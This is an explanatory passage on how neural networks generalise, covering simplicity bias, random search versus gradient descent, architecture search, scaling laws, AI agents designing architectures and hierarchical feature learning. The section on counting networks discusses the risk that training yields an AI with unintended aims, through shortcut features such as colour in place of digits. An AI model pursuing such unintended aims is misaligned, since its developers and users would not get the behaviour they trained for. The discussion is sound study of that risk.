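Suppose a program labels n images as either 0 or 7 by tossing a coin for each one. It labels them all correctly with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For 16 images this is 1 in 65,536, and a computer can easily make that many attempts. For 32 images it is about 1 in 4.3 billion, and for 100 it is about 1 in 10³⁰. With ten categories, the chance is already 1 in 10³⁰ for 30 images, and real training sets are far larger.

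Coin tossing would also be useless on new examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, illustrate this with functions that give a yes-or-no answer for each of the 128 combinations of seven on/off inputs. If the training data give the answers for 64 combinations, the other 64 answers could be anything, so 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the data perfectly. A function chosen at random from these gets about half of the new answers right, no better than chance.

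### Simplicity bias

Random weights do better than coin tosses because many different sets of weights compute the same function, and simple functions get the largest share of the possible weights. For example, suppose a single neuron with two on/off inputs answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above 0, and each of w₁, w₂ and b is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Two such inputs allow 16 possible functions. The two simplest, "always yes" and "always no", together come up in 54% of draws, although they are only 12.5% of the functions. Twelve others come up in 2% to 4% of draws each. The last two depend on whether the inputs differ, and they never come up because one neuron can't compute them.

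The bias remains in networks that can compute every function. Mingard and his co-authors drew 100 million sets of weights for a ten-layer network with seven on/off inputs. They measured each function's complexity by how far a compression program could shorten the list of its 128 answers. The probability of a function with complexity K was roughly proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, while the number of functions with that complexity grows roughly as 2ᴷ. There are about a thousand functions with K = 10 and a million with K = 20, but each of the million is about a thousand times less likely. A random draw is therefore about as likely to produce a function from one group as from the other.

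The researchers then weakened the bias to see whether it mattered. They used tanh, a smooth nonlinear function that levels off at −1 and 1, and drew larger weights, which makes tanh networks compute more complex functions. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations until every answer was right, and tested them on the rest. When the correct function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias made far more mistakes. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function in these networks, but this wasn't enough to offset the huge number of complex ones. When the correct function was very complex, both kinds of network did badly. A simplicity bias helps only because real tasks tend to have simple regularities.

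The same bias makes guessing more likely to succeed than coin tossing. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) summarise the reasoning in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. If a random network computes the correct function with probability p, guess and check needs at most 1/p guesses on average, however many training examples there are. Suppose p is one in a million. With 175 examples, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about a 1 in 100 million chance of getting them all right by luck. The chance that any such function passes in a million guesses is therefore about 1%. So if guessing finds a network quickly, that network will probably generalise. For recognising photographs, though, p would be far too small for guessing to be practical.

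Not every network has a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and measured how smoothly their outputs varied across a grid of inputs. Nearly all ReLU networks computed simple, slowly varying functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. With tanh or sine in place of ReLU, deeper networks and those with larger weights computed much more complex functions. Residual connections and layer normalisation (which rescales the activations within a layer) pushed networks towards simplicity, while multiplying activations together, as attention does, pushed them towards complexity. An untrained GPT-2, which combines all three, still produced fairly repetitive text.

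Teney and colleagues also found tasks where the usual bias is harmful. In one, the network had to add up several whole numbers, divide the total by 10, 7 or 4, and report whether the remainder was small. Dividing by a smaller number makes the answer switch more often as the total rises. ReLU networks learned the training examples perfectly in all three versions but generalised only in the easiest. Some networks with other nonlinear functions generalised in all three after careful tuning.

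### The volume hypothesis

Simplicity bias suggests that a typical network that fits the training data might generalise well, even if it wasn't found by gradient descent. The volume hypothesis is a strong version of this idea. Each set of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and the volume of a region is the probability that a random draw of weights lands in it. The hypothesis is that, among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill a much larger volume than those that don't.

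An early experiment suggested that generalisation depends little on the training method. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2020) trained an image network with 11 methods that use gradients and two that don't. With all 13, the network generalised far better than a linear model.

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried guess and check itself. With small training sets, the guessed networks were about as accurate on test images as those trained by SGD. They concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the training method. Teney and colleagues later reported that this result disappears in a network built to have no simplicity bias, so it depends on the architecture.

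Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the earlier study's starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used each method to produce 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly labelled 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the earlier study's starting weights, drawn evenly from −1 to 1, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard choice of starting weights, SGD reached 96.3% and guessing's accuracy didn't change.

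The scale of the weights explains the difference. In these ReLU networks, multiplying all the weights in a layer by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number, so the category with the highest score stays the same. Guess and check depends only on which category that is, so scale doesn't affect it. SGD depends on the loss, which for two categories is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the correct category's lead over the other. A lead of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47, which training can still reduce a lot. If the weights make every output 40 times larger, the lead becomes 20 and the loss about 0.000000002. The gradient is just as tiny, so training practically stops as soon as the labels are right, even if a small change to an image would change its label.

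Peleg and Hein also used SGD to train guessed networks that already fitted the 16 images, and nearly all of them became more accurate on the test images. This is direct evidence that SGD does more than find a typical solution, at least with so few images. But the guessed networks' accuracy of 82.8% is far above the 50% expected from chance, so the architecture also contributes a lot.

Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width made little difference to networks found by guessing. Random wide networks were at least as likely as narrow ones to fit the training images. Adding layers made guessed networks generalise worse, while SGD-trained networks got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general. The training sets had at most 32 images in two categories, because the computation needed for guessing grows so quickly with the number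 of images.

### Proofs about width and depth

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves results for a simpler problem, which is to recover a table of numbers from partial information, given that the table has a simple structure. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of the same row. If the first row is (1, 2) and the second starts with 3, the missing number must be 6. The network represents the table as a product of several tables of weights, sometimes with a nonlinear function between them.

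They proved that guessing gets worse as the network gets wider. Each number in the table becomes a sum of more random terms, and in the limit the numbers are independent of each other. A guess that happens to match 1, 2 and 3 then does no better on the missing 6 than a random network that ignores the training data. The training method provably matters in one version of this problem, with two layers and no nonlinear function, because an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent recovers the table there if it starts from very small weights.

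Depth has the opposite effect. Multiplying many random tables together makes the rows of the product nearly multiples of one another, so a randomly guessed deep network tends to have the right kind of structure. Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing becomes nearly perfect as the number of layers grows. This doesn't contradict Peleg and Hein's results on images, because the proof only covers networks with no nonlinear function and tables with this simple structure. The proof about width excludes ReLU, and the researchers couldn't test ReLU experimentally because guessing took too long.

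In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a more encouraging result for ReLU networks. They consider a network chosen at random from all those of width W and depth D that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the random network's error rate is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a large network of width 1,000 and depth 10 and a smaller one of width 10 and depth 3, wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The number of examples needed for good generalisation therefore grows much more slowly than the number of weights.

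The proof embeds the small network inside the large one. This can be done in a vast number of ways, because the spare neurons can have many different weights without affecting the output much. These copies take up so much of the volume that a random choice is unlikely to land on a network that fits the data but generalises badly. A weaker guarantee holds even if some training labels are wrong.

This doesn't show that guessing is as good as gradient descent. The bound is an upper limit on the error, and it becomes useless if the width grows while the number of examples stays fixed. Alexander and colleagues proved that guessing can fail in that situation. Madhow and Wang also note that their random learner is infeasible to run.

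### Larger training sets

Researchers can study typical solutions without finding them by pure guessing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how much of the weight space has a given combination of training loss and test performance. On four tasks, typical networks that fitted the training data well generally matched or beat networks trained by SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, but the advantage was smaller in wider networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. The training sets were also larger than those Peleg and Hein used for guessing.

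Pakman and his co-authors suspected that the number of training examples could explain the conflict with Peleg and Hein. They tested networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, on ten-category tasks. Their program moves from one network to another by flipping a few weights at a time. It continually estimates how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy, and uses these estimates to avoid staying among the most common combinations. If a proposed change leads to a combination that seems ten times as common as the current one, the program accepts it one time in ten. If the new combination seems rarer, the program always accepts it. Once the program visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show which test accuracy is most common among networks that fit every training image. The longest run took almost four weeks.

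The table shows the percentage test accuracy on MNIST for the simplest of the three designs. Full gradient descent uses all the training images at every step.

| Training images | Typical network that fits | Full gradient descent | Gap | SGD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 55.9 | 27.4 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 78.3 | 11.7 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 81.7 | 6.7 |

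Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most when data are scarce, and that typical solutions catch up as the data increase. Most of their other comparisons fit this pattern. One exception was a deeper network on MNIST, where the gap to full gradient descent fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

Any two methods must get closer in accuracy as they both approach 100%, so their errors are also worth comparing. With 30 images, the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as full gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. Whether random solutions are catching up therefore depends on the measure and on the version of gradient descent. Gradient training was still ahead in every comparison at 600 images. Nobody knows whether the trend continues for large networks, which train on millions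 of examples and have weights that can take many more than two values.

On the evidence so far, random guessing would find networks that generalise far better than chance, but usually not as well as networks trained with properly set up gradient descent.

### Lottery tickets

Luck can also matter in the random weights from which gradient descent starts. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a large network with random starting weights contains a much smaller network that could reach similar accuracy if trained alone from the same starting weights. They call this smaller network a winning ticket.

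Researchers trained a full network, removed the connections with the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to the values they had before training. On small image tasks, the reduced networks then trained about as well as the full one. When the researchers kept the same connections but drew new random weights, the networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The starting weights therefore mattered, as well as the pattern of connections.

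The original procedure often failed in larger networks. Frankle and other colleagues later found that it could work if they reset the weights to their values from early in training, after gradient descent had already changed them. The claim about the initial random weights is therefore best supported in small networks. A winning ticket is also only a good starting point for training. Larger networks contain more possible tickets, which might help explain why extra width improves SGD but not guessing, though this is a conjecture.

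### Counting the networks that pass

Some people who worry about advanced AI use a counting argument. They say that many different networks could pass the same training, but only a few would have the aims the developers intended, so training will probably produce an AI with unintended aims. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their book that a powerful AI's preferences might even differ from one training run to the next.

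A simple count is misleading because it would also lead us to expect networks never to generalise. Of the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit Mingard's 64 training examples, nearly all do badly on the other 64, yet trained networks do well when the correct function is simple. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made this objection to counting arguments in 2024. The count leaves out how likely training is to produce each function, and simplicity bias makes some functions enormously more likely than others. Networks with very different weights can also behave in nearly the same way, so a large number of possible networks doesn't imply a large number of possible behaviours.

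Mingard and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on the same examples from different starting weights, and despite the bias, the networks learned many different functions. With the stronger simplicity bias, the most common function was usually simpler than the correct one.

A bias towards simple functions also does not necessarily favour the intended function. Teney and colleagues tested this with a choice much like the one between shape and colour in Cotra's thneeb example. They trained networks on images that each contained a handwritten digit and a band of colour. The correct output was a number that rose with both the digit's value and the strength of the colour, so a network could succeed in training by using either. They then tested the networks on images where only the digit or only the colour matched the correct output. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour, which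 is easier to use than a digit's shape. Those with a moderate bias did best at reading the digits.

If the developers wanted a digit reader, the colour rule is a failure, but it would count as good generalisation on one of the two test sets. This is also a problem for the volume hypothesis. As Pakman and colleagues point out, whether a network "generalises well" depends on what we test it on, and we can't determine that from the training data alone.

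A better version of the safety argument would therefore depend on which functions are simplest for the network, given all its training data, rather than on the count. Those functions can be hard for people to predict. For example, Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that image classifiers often use patterns that people don't notice but that do help to predict the label.

People who accept all of this still disagree about how reliably data can make a network learn what developers want. The more optimistic think a huge amount of human writing contains so many examples of what people mean and value that a simple function fitting all of it will be close to what we want. The more pessimistic think developers don't know which data would rule out every unwanted alternative, and that reinforcement learning makes this harder because a badly designed reward can favour the wrong behaviour. In the experiment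 with digits, developers could fix the problem by adding training images in which the colour doesn't match the digit, but they would first have to notice that the network could use the colour.

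## How much of designing a network is trial and error?

Gradient descent sets the weights, but someone first has to choose the architecture and the training procedure. These choices include settings called hyperparameters, such as the number of layers, the width of each layer and the step size. The choices affect which solutions a network tends to find, as the last section showed for the nonlinear function and the starting weights.

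Backpropagation can't adjust the number of layers, because a network can't have 10.1 layers and there is no slope to calculate. The step size can vary smoothly, but its effect on the final network appears only after training, so finding its slope would mean applying backpropagation to the entire training run. Developers usually pick some settings, train a network with them and measure its accuracy on a validation set, which is separate from the training and test examples. Then they try other settings.

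Designing a network is trial and error in the ordinary sense. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI experts learn "many subtle tricks" by experimenting with the code that trains a network. Their phrase "trial and error" describes this work better than it describes how the weights are set. The trials also take far more computation, since each one is a whole training run, whereas testing a random change to the weights can take a single forward pass.

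### Random trials and grids

Bergstra and Bengio (2012) showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* that drawing every setting at random for each trial is usually better than searching a grid. A grid search, the more obvious method, tries every combination of a few values for each setting, so seven settings with four values each require 4⁷ = 16,384 training runs.

When the step size matters a great deal and a second setting hardly matters, a three-by-three grid of nine trials tests only three step sizes, each three times with nearly the same result. Nine random trials test nine step sizes. The difference grows with the number of settings. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials over six settings, where a grid tests about two values of each setting and random search tests 60.

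Bergstra and Bengio tried this with small networks on eight image tasks, such as reading digits on cluttered backgrounds and telling tall rectangles from wide ones. An earlier study had tuned networks for the same tasks with grids that averaged 100 trials. Random search did as well or better with eight trials. Only one to four of the seven settings made much difference on any one task. The step size always mattered, but the other important settings varied from task to task, so no single small grid could have suited all eight.

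Random guessing is practical for a handful of hyperparameters but hopeless for a billion weights, because the number of trials needed grows quickly with the number of settings that matter. If a fraction p of all combinations is good, the probability that T random trials all miss is (1 − p)ᵀ. If four settings matter and the good values cover half the range of each, p is 1/16, and 47 trials have a 95% chance of at least one success. With ten such settings, the same chance takes about 3,070 trials. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the general formula, which doesn't depend on the number of unimportant settings.

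An experienced person can still do better than random search. Bergstra and Bengio also compared random search with an expert who had tuned the 32 settings of an older type of network by combining grid search with manual adjustments. Random search matched the expert on four tasks, did better on one and did worse on two.

### Searching for architectures

In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) trained one network, the controller, to design others. The controller describes a convolutional network one choice at a time. For each layer, it picks the filters' height and width from four sizes each, and the number of filters from four options. That gives 64 possible layers, and 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, possible 15-layer networks, not counting variations in the connections that skip layers. A program then trains the proposed network, and its validation accuracy determines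 the controller's reward. The controller learns much as a language model does with GRPO, except that the program compares each reward with a running average of recent ones.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the best one misclassified 3.65% of the test images, close to the 3.46% for the best hand-designed network in the comparison. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports that the search used 800 graphics chips for two weeks, and describes the work as the start of the field's modern revival.

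Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, doubted that such elaborate methods were necessary. Other researchers had compared their methods with random search, but had tried very few random designs. One team compared ENAS, a successor to Zoph and Le's method that needed much less computation, with a single random design. Li and Talwalkar gave random search as much computation as DARTS, a leading method. They trained every design briefly, then trained the best quarter four times as long, and so on. Stopping weak designs early let them test more than 300. The table shows their comparison on a standard collection of English text, where lower perplexity is better.

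| Method | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Random search, 8 designs (from the DARTS paper) | 59.4 |
| Random search with early stopping, over 300 designs | 56.4 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| The ENAS design, retrained with the DARTS code | 58.6 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| Random search with shared weights, two runs | 55.5 and 56.5 |
| Best hand-designed network | 54.4 |

Random search with shared weights trains one set of weights for all the designs, using a different random design for each batch of data. It then scores 2,000 random designs with those weights and retrains the best one from scratch. Two runs of this method differed by 1.0, which is more than the gap between DARTS and random search with early stopping, so the exact ranking is unreliable. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 recent papers and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

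Random search may have worked so well because people had already done much of the design. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* suggests that years of work on the same few datasets had produced lists of options so well tuned that even a random combination was often good.

*DARTS* (2018) avoids separate trials by using gradients to adjust the choice of architecture. Suppose a layer can either apply a filter, which outputs 1, or pass on its input of 0.2 unchanged. DARTS runs both and mixes the results. Each option has an adjustable score, and the softmax function converts the scores into shares of the mix. If both scores are 0, each option has a 50% share and the output is 0.6. If the output f should be 1 and the loss is ½(f − 1)², the slope of the loss is −0.08 for the filter's score and 0.08 for the other score. With a step size of 5, the scores become 0.4 and −0.4, the filter's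 share rises to 69% and the output rises to 0.75.

The search alternates between adjusting the weights on training data and adjusting the scores on validation data. In principle, it should retrain the weights fully before judging each change to the scores, but DARTS takes a single gradient step instead, according to *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* (2019). Li and Talwalkar allotted 10 GPU-days to a DARTS run on CIFAR-10, whereas 800 chips running for two weeks amount to 11,200. But at the end, DARTS keeps only the option with the largest share in each place, so the final network isn't the mixture that the search improved. In some cases, DARTS chose mostly connections that pass their input on unchanged, and the resulting networks performed badly.

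Developers of large language models now rarely search for a whole architecture in these ways. They usually start from the transformer, change a few parts based on experience or small experiments, and then do very few full-size training runs.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Small experiments can mislead. In Li and Talwalkar's study, one of four designs tied for second after 300 passes through the training data but came last after 3,600. Developers therefore need to know which results will hold in a larger run.

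A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first number is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula adds 0.05 for Gopher's limited size and 0.25 for its limited data, giving a predicted loss of 1.99. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens needs about the same computation, but the formula adds 0.08 and 0.16, giving a predicted loss of 1.94. Hoffmann's team trained this smaller model, called Chinchilla, and it scored about seven percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU,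 the multiple-choice test of knowledge. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

Scaling laws have also been wrong. One that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 encouraged developers to build models that were too large for their training data. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed this partly to the step-size schedule, a hyperparameter that the earlier runs had not matched to the length of training. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI found that the formula above fitted the Chinchilla data poorly, and that the exponent for data should be about 0.37 instead of 0.28. Predicting the loss well is also not enough to predict which abilities a model will have. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's success on some programming problems, but found other abilities much harder to forecast.

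Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, deals with a different problem. The best step size for a narrow network is often too large for a wide one. With Adam, a common version of gradient descent, the first step changes every weight by roughly the step size. If a neuron has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and its weights all move in the same direction with a step size of 0.001, its total changes by 0.1. With 10,000 inputs, the same step changes the total by 10, which could easily ruin training. μP makes the step size in such layers inversely proportional to the width, so the neuron with 100 times as many inputs gets a step size of 0.00001, and its total also changes by 0.1. Its other rules set the scale of the starting weights and of the network's output.

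Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues tested μP in 2022 by tuning a language model with 40 million weights and using the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model. But settings meant to prevent overfitting didn't carry over reliably. The theory covers changes in width, and carrying settings over to deeper networks worked only in some designs. In 2024, Lucas Lingle tested μP on transformers with up to 10 billion weights. The best step size usually carried over, but some common design choices, such as trainable scaling factors in the normalisation layers, prevented this.

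Neither method removes trial and error, since someone still has to run the small experiments.

### AI agents that propose designs

Language models can now do some of this experimenting. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has language models edit a program, scores each new version automatically and starts further edits from the best ones. It made one important operation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The method only works on problems where a program can score the answer.

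In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a system of agents called ASI-Arch to search for new linear attention architectures. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which becomes slow for long texts, while linear attention updates a fixed-size memory with each token. In 1,773 experiments, ASI-Arch found 105 designs that Xu and colleagues call state of the art. The best design's improvement over DeltaNet, an existing design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another well-known design.

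The figure of 105 is less impressive than it sounds. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same two totals for its own search, which suggests that both papers describe the same search, so they probably shouldn't count as independent evidence. *ASI-Evolve* counts a design among the 105 if it beat DeltaNet, which was no longer the strongest alternative. Only five of the designs went on to large-scale tests. The agents also had existing research to draw on, since *ASI-Evolve* describes giving its system about 150 notes from 100 research papers.

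Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used far fewer trials. They set up 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as researchers with different backgrounds, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. In each of 80 rounds, one agent proposed a design and two others reviewed it. If the design passed, another agent wrote the code. The program chose the proposer using each agent's average past success, plus a bonus for agents with few recent turns. Of the proposed designs, 63 reached evaluation, each as a network with about 150 million weights.

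The winning design adds a second memory, a vector, to the matrix that the starting design used. One agent had proposed correcting the matrix first and the vector second whenever the network made an error. This improved text prediction but worsened retrieval and common-sense reasoning. Another agent learned from that failure and reversed the order, which produced the winning design. So the agents used trial and error, but they had a reason for each guess and learned more from a failed trial than just its score.

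Picking the best of 63 designs also favours lucky ones, and the scores used in the search overstated the improvement. In those scores, retrieval accuracy rose from 28.9% for the starting design to 50.0% for the chosen one. In the full test, which required the model to generate its answers, it rose from 25.8% to 29.8%, and common-sense accuracy fell slightly. In networks with 1.3 billion weights, the chosen design still had the best average in every category, though some of the margins were small, such as 33.4% against 33.2% for an older design on retrieval from real documents.

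How the agents were organised seemed to matter. The best design scored 1.04 on the search's combined measure, compared with 0.54 when the agents had no special backgrounds and 0.56 when they kept no private notes between rounds. Each arrangement was tried in only one search, so chance could account for part of the difference. In another search, Liu and colleagues scored designs only on how well they predicted text. The winner predicted the last words of passages much better but was worse at retrieval, common-sense reasoning and predicting Wikipedia text, so even when agents run the trials, somebody has to decide what counts as success.

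Recent tests suggest that agents are weaker at that kind of decision. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a report from the evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Models are still weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI. According to the same article, METR's staff didn't consider any of these designs useful, although the best models had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

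Agents' effect on the speed of real research is harder to measure. In a pilot study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training script run faster with an AI model's help. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Opus 4.6. The study compares two models on one task with an easily measured result, and doesn't show how much faster either is than working without AI. METR also studied the whole research process at Anthropic and found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

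## Why does training produce features in layers?

Developers choose how many layers a network has, but they don't program the early layers to detect edges or the later ones to detect wheels. Gradient descent only lowers the loss. The features still mostly run from simple to complex, so this order must come from the network's design, the data, or the way gradient descent changes the weights. Convolution explains part of the order, but it doesn't determine what each neuron responds to.

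A popular explanation is that depth helps when things consist of parts, which consist of smaller parts. For example, faces contain eyes, which contain edges. A network that can detect an eye can reuse that detector for every face, instead of learning each arrangement of edges separately. Nobody can yet calculate what a large network will learn from photographs, so researchers test the explanation on simplified data and networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, lists research on cases simple enough to analyze as one of five bodies of work that point towards a theory.

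### The Random Hierarchy Model

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of artificial tasks called the Random Hierarchy Model. A program starts with a class, such as "dog", and replaces it with a short sequence of high-level features. It then replaces each feature with a sequence of lower-level ones, and so on down to the symbols that the network receives as input. Every class or feature has several equally likely replacements, called synonyms. The program draws the replacement rules at random once, then keeps them fixed. No sequence can come from two different features, so each sequence identifies the feature it replaced.

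Suppose there are eight classes and three levels with eight features each, and each class or feature can be replaced by any of eight pairs of features from the next level down. A class becomes two features, then four, then eight input symbols, which allows 8⁸, or about 16.8 million, inputs. Someone who knew the rules could find the class in seven look-ups. They would look up which feature produced each of the four pairs of symbols, do the same for the two resulting pairs, and then look up which class produced the final pair. A network whose layers did this would fit the layered-detector picture exactly.

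Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the task had levels. The test error fell below a tenth of the error from random guessing once the number of training examples reached about

P = n_c × mᴸ,

where n_c is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms and L the number of levels. In the example, P is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, or one in every 4,096 possible inputs. Fully connected networks with enough layers gave similar results. Networks with only two layers needed a fixed share of all possible inputs.

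| Levels | Input symbols | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

Each extra level doubles the length of the input. This squares the number of possible inputs but only multiplies the examples a deep network needs by eight. However, the researchers measured the two-layer networks only on tasks with two levels, where the gap is still small, so the huge gap at higher levels is an extrapolation.

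### Learning synonyms by counting

The formula follows from what a network could learn by counting how often each pair of symbols appears in each class. In the three-level example, a class can lead to the first pair of symbols through 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of choices. There are 64 possible pairs, so on average eight sequences produce each one. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by roughly √8, or 35% of the average, and some pairs are more common in some classes than in others. Within any class, synonyms are equally common, because the feature above them produces them equally often. A network can therefore group synonyms without knowing the rules.

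With too few examples, random error hides these differences. There are 8 × 64 = 512 combinations of class and pair, so 512 examples provide about one of each, and the random error in each count is about 100%. With 4,096 examples there are about eight of each, and the error falls to 35%, the same size as the differences. In general, the error matches the differences at n_c × mᴸ examples.

To test whether trained networks group synonyms, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced every pair in an input with a random synonym and measured how much each layer's activations changed. They divided this by the change from switching to an unrelated input, so a layer unaffected by synonym swaps scores 0. The second layer's score dropped sharply at about n_c × mᴸ examples, the same point at which the network learned the task. In a network trained on a three-level task, the layers came to mirror the task's levels.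 Swaps of input pairs no longer affected the second layer or those above it, swaps one level up no longer affected the third layer or those above it, and swaps at the top level no longer affected the fourth.

The network learned all the levels at about the same training-set size, rather than one at a time as the set grew. By contrast, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, learned only some of the rules from medium-sized sets. The sequences they produced followed the low-level rules but didn't fit together as a whole. The models needed about mᴸ⁺¹ examples to learn all the rules.

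Deep networks can fail to learn a task even when it has levels. Cagnetta and colleagues also chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class. Someone who knew the rules could still decode these inputs, but deep networks stayed close to random guessing even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, especially when each level had more than two features. Gradient descent seems to find the parts only if each part gives some information about the class on its own.

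Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, proved that a deep convolutional network can learn these tasks from roughly mᴸ examples when gradient descent trains one layer at a time. They give three conditions under which this approach works more generally:

- The label is correlated with the low-level parts.
- A lower layer, when trained on the label, doesn't fit patterns that belong to higher levels.
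- The next layer can reuse what the lower layer learns.

The proof assumes the network is given the correct grouping of symbols in advance, and the claim that shallow networks need vastly more examples is still a conjecture. Backpropagation through all the layers may not be essential. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) cites a method called CLAPP that learned the same hierarchy without it, from a similar number of examples.

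### Turning a triple into a pair

A smaller example shows how one layer can make the next layer's task easier. Suppose the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct output is y = x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. When x₃ is −1, the two terms cancel and y is 0. When x₃ is 1, y is 2 if x₁ and x₂ match and −2 if they differ.

A simple way to look for useful pairs is to multiply y by the product of two inputs and average over all eight cases. A pair unrelated to y gives 0. For the first pair, y·x₁x₂ = 1 + x₃, because any input squared is 1. Since x₃ averages 0, the result is 1. The other two pairs both give 0, so the first layer can find x₁x₂.

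If the first layer passes on both this new feature, u, and x₃, the second layer has to learn y = u + ux₃. The product y·ux₃ = x₃ + 1 also averages 1. The product of three inputs has become a product of two features, and the second layer can find it in the same way.

But if y = x₁x₂x₃ alone, the first layer does not learn any pair, because multiplying y by the product of any two inputs leaves the third, which averages 0. The second layer could easily combine u with x₃, but these averages provide no signal for the first layer to compute u. The same thing happens in the version of the Random Hierarchy Model where every pair is equally common in every class.

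*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) tested a longer version with 30 inputs. The target was the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, continuing up to the product of the first ten inputs. A five-layer residual network trained by SGD learned it almost perfectly, picking up the terms in order of length. With the same settings, the network made no progress on the product of ten inputs alone. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs from 30, and getting nine right gives no sign of being close. In the sum, each term adds only one input to the term before it. The paper also proves that layer-by-layer training can efficiently learn functions with this staircase structure, using networks whose neurons square their totals.

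### Neural Low-Degree Filtering

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, turned this kind of search into a complete procedure for building a network. They first shift the labels so that they average 0. Each layer then takes the current features, which for the first layer are the raw inputs, and goes through these steps:

1. For each training example, multiply every pair of features together, including each feature with itself, and multiply the result by the label.
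2. Average over all the examples. This gives a table with one row and one column per feature.
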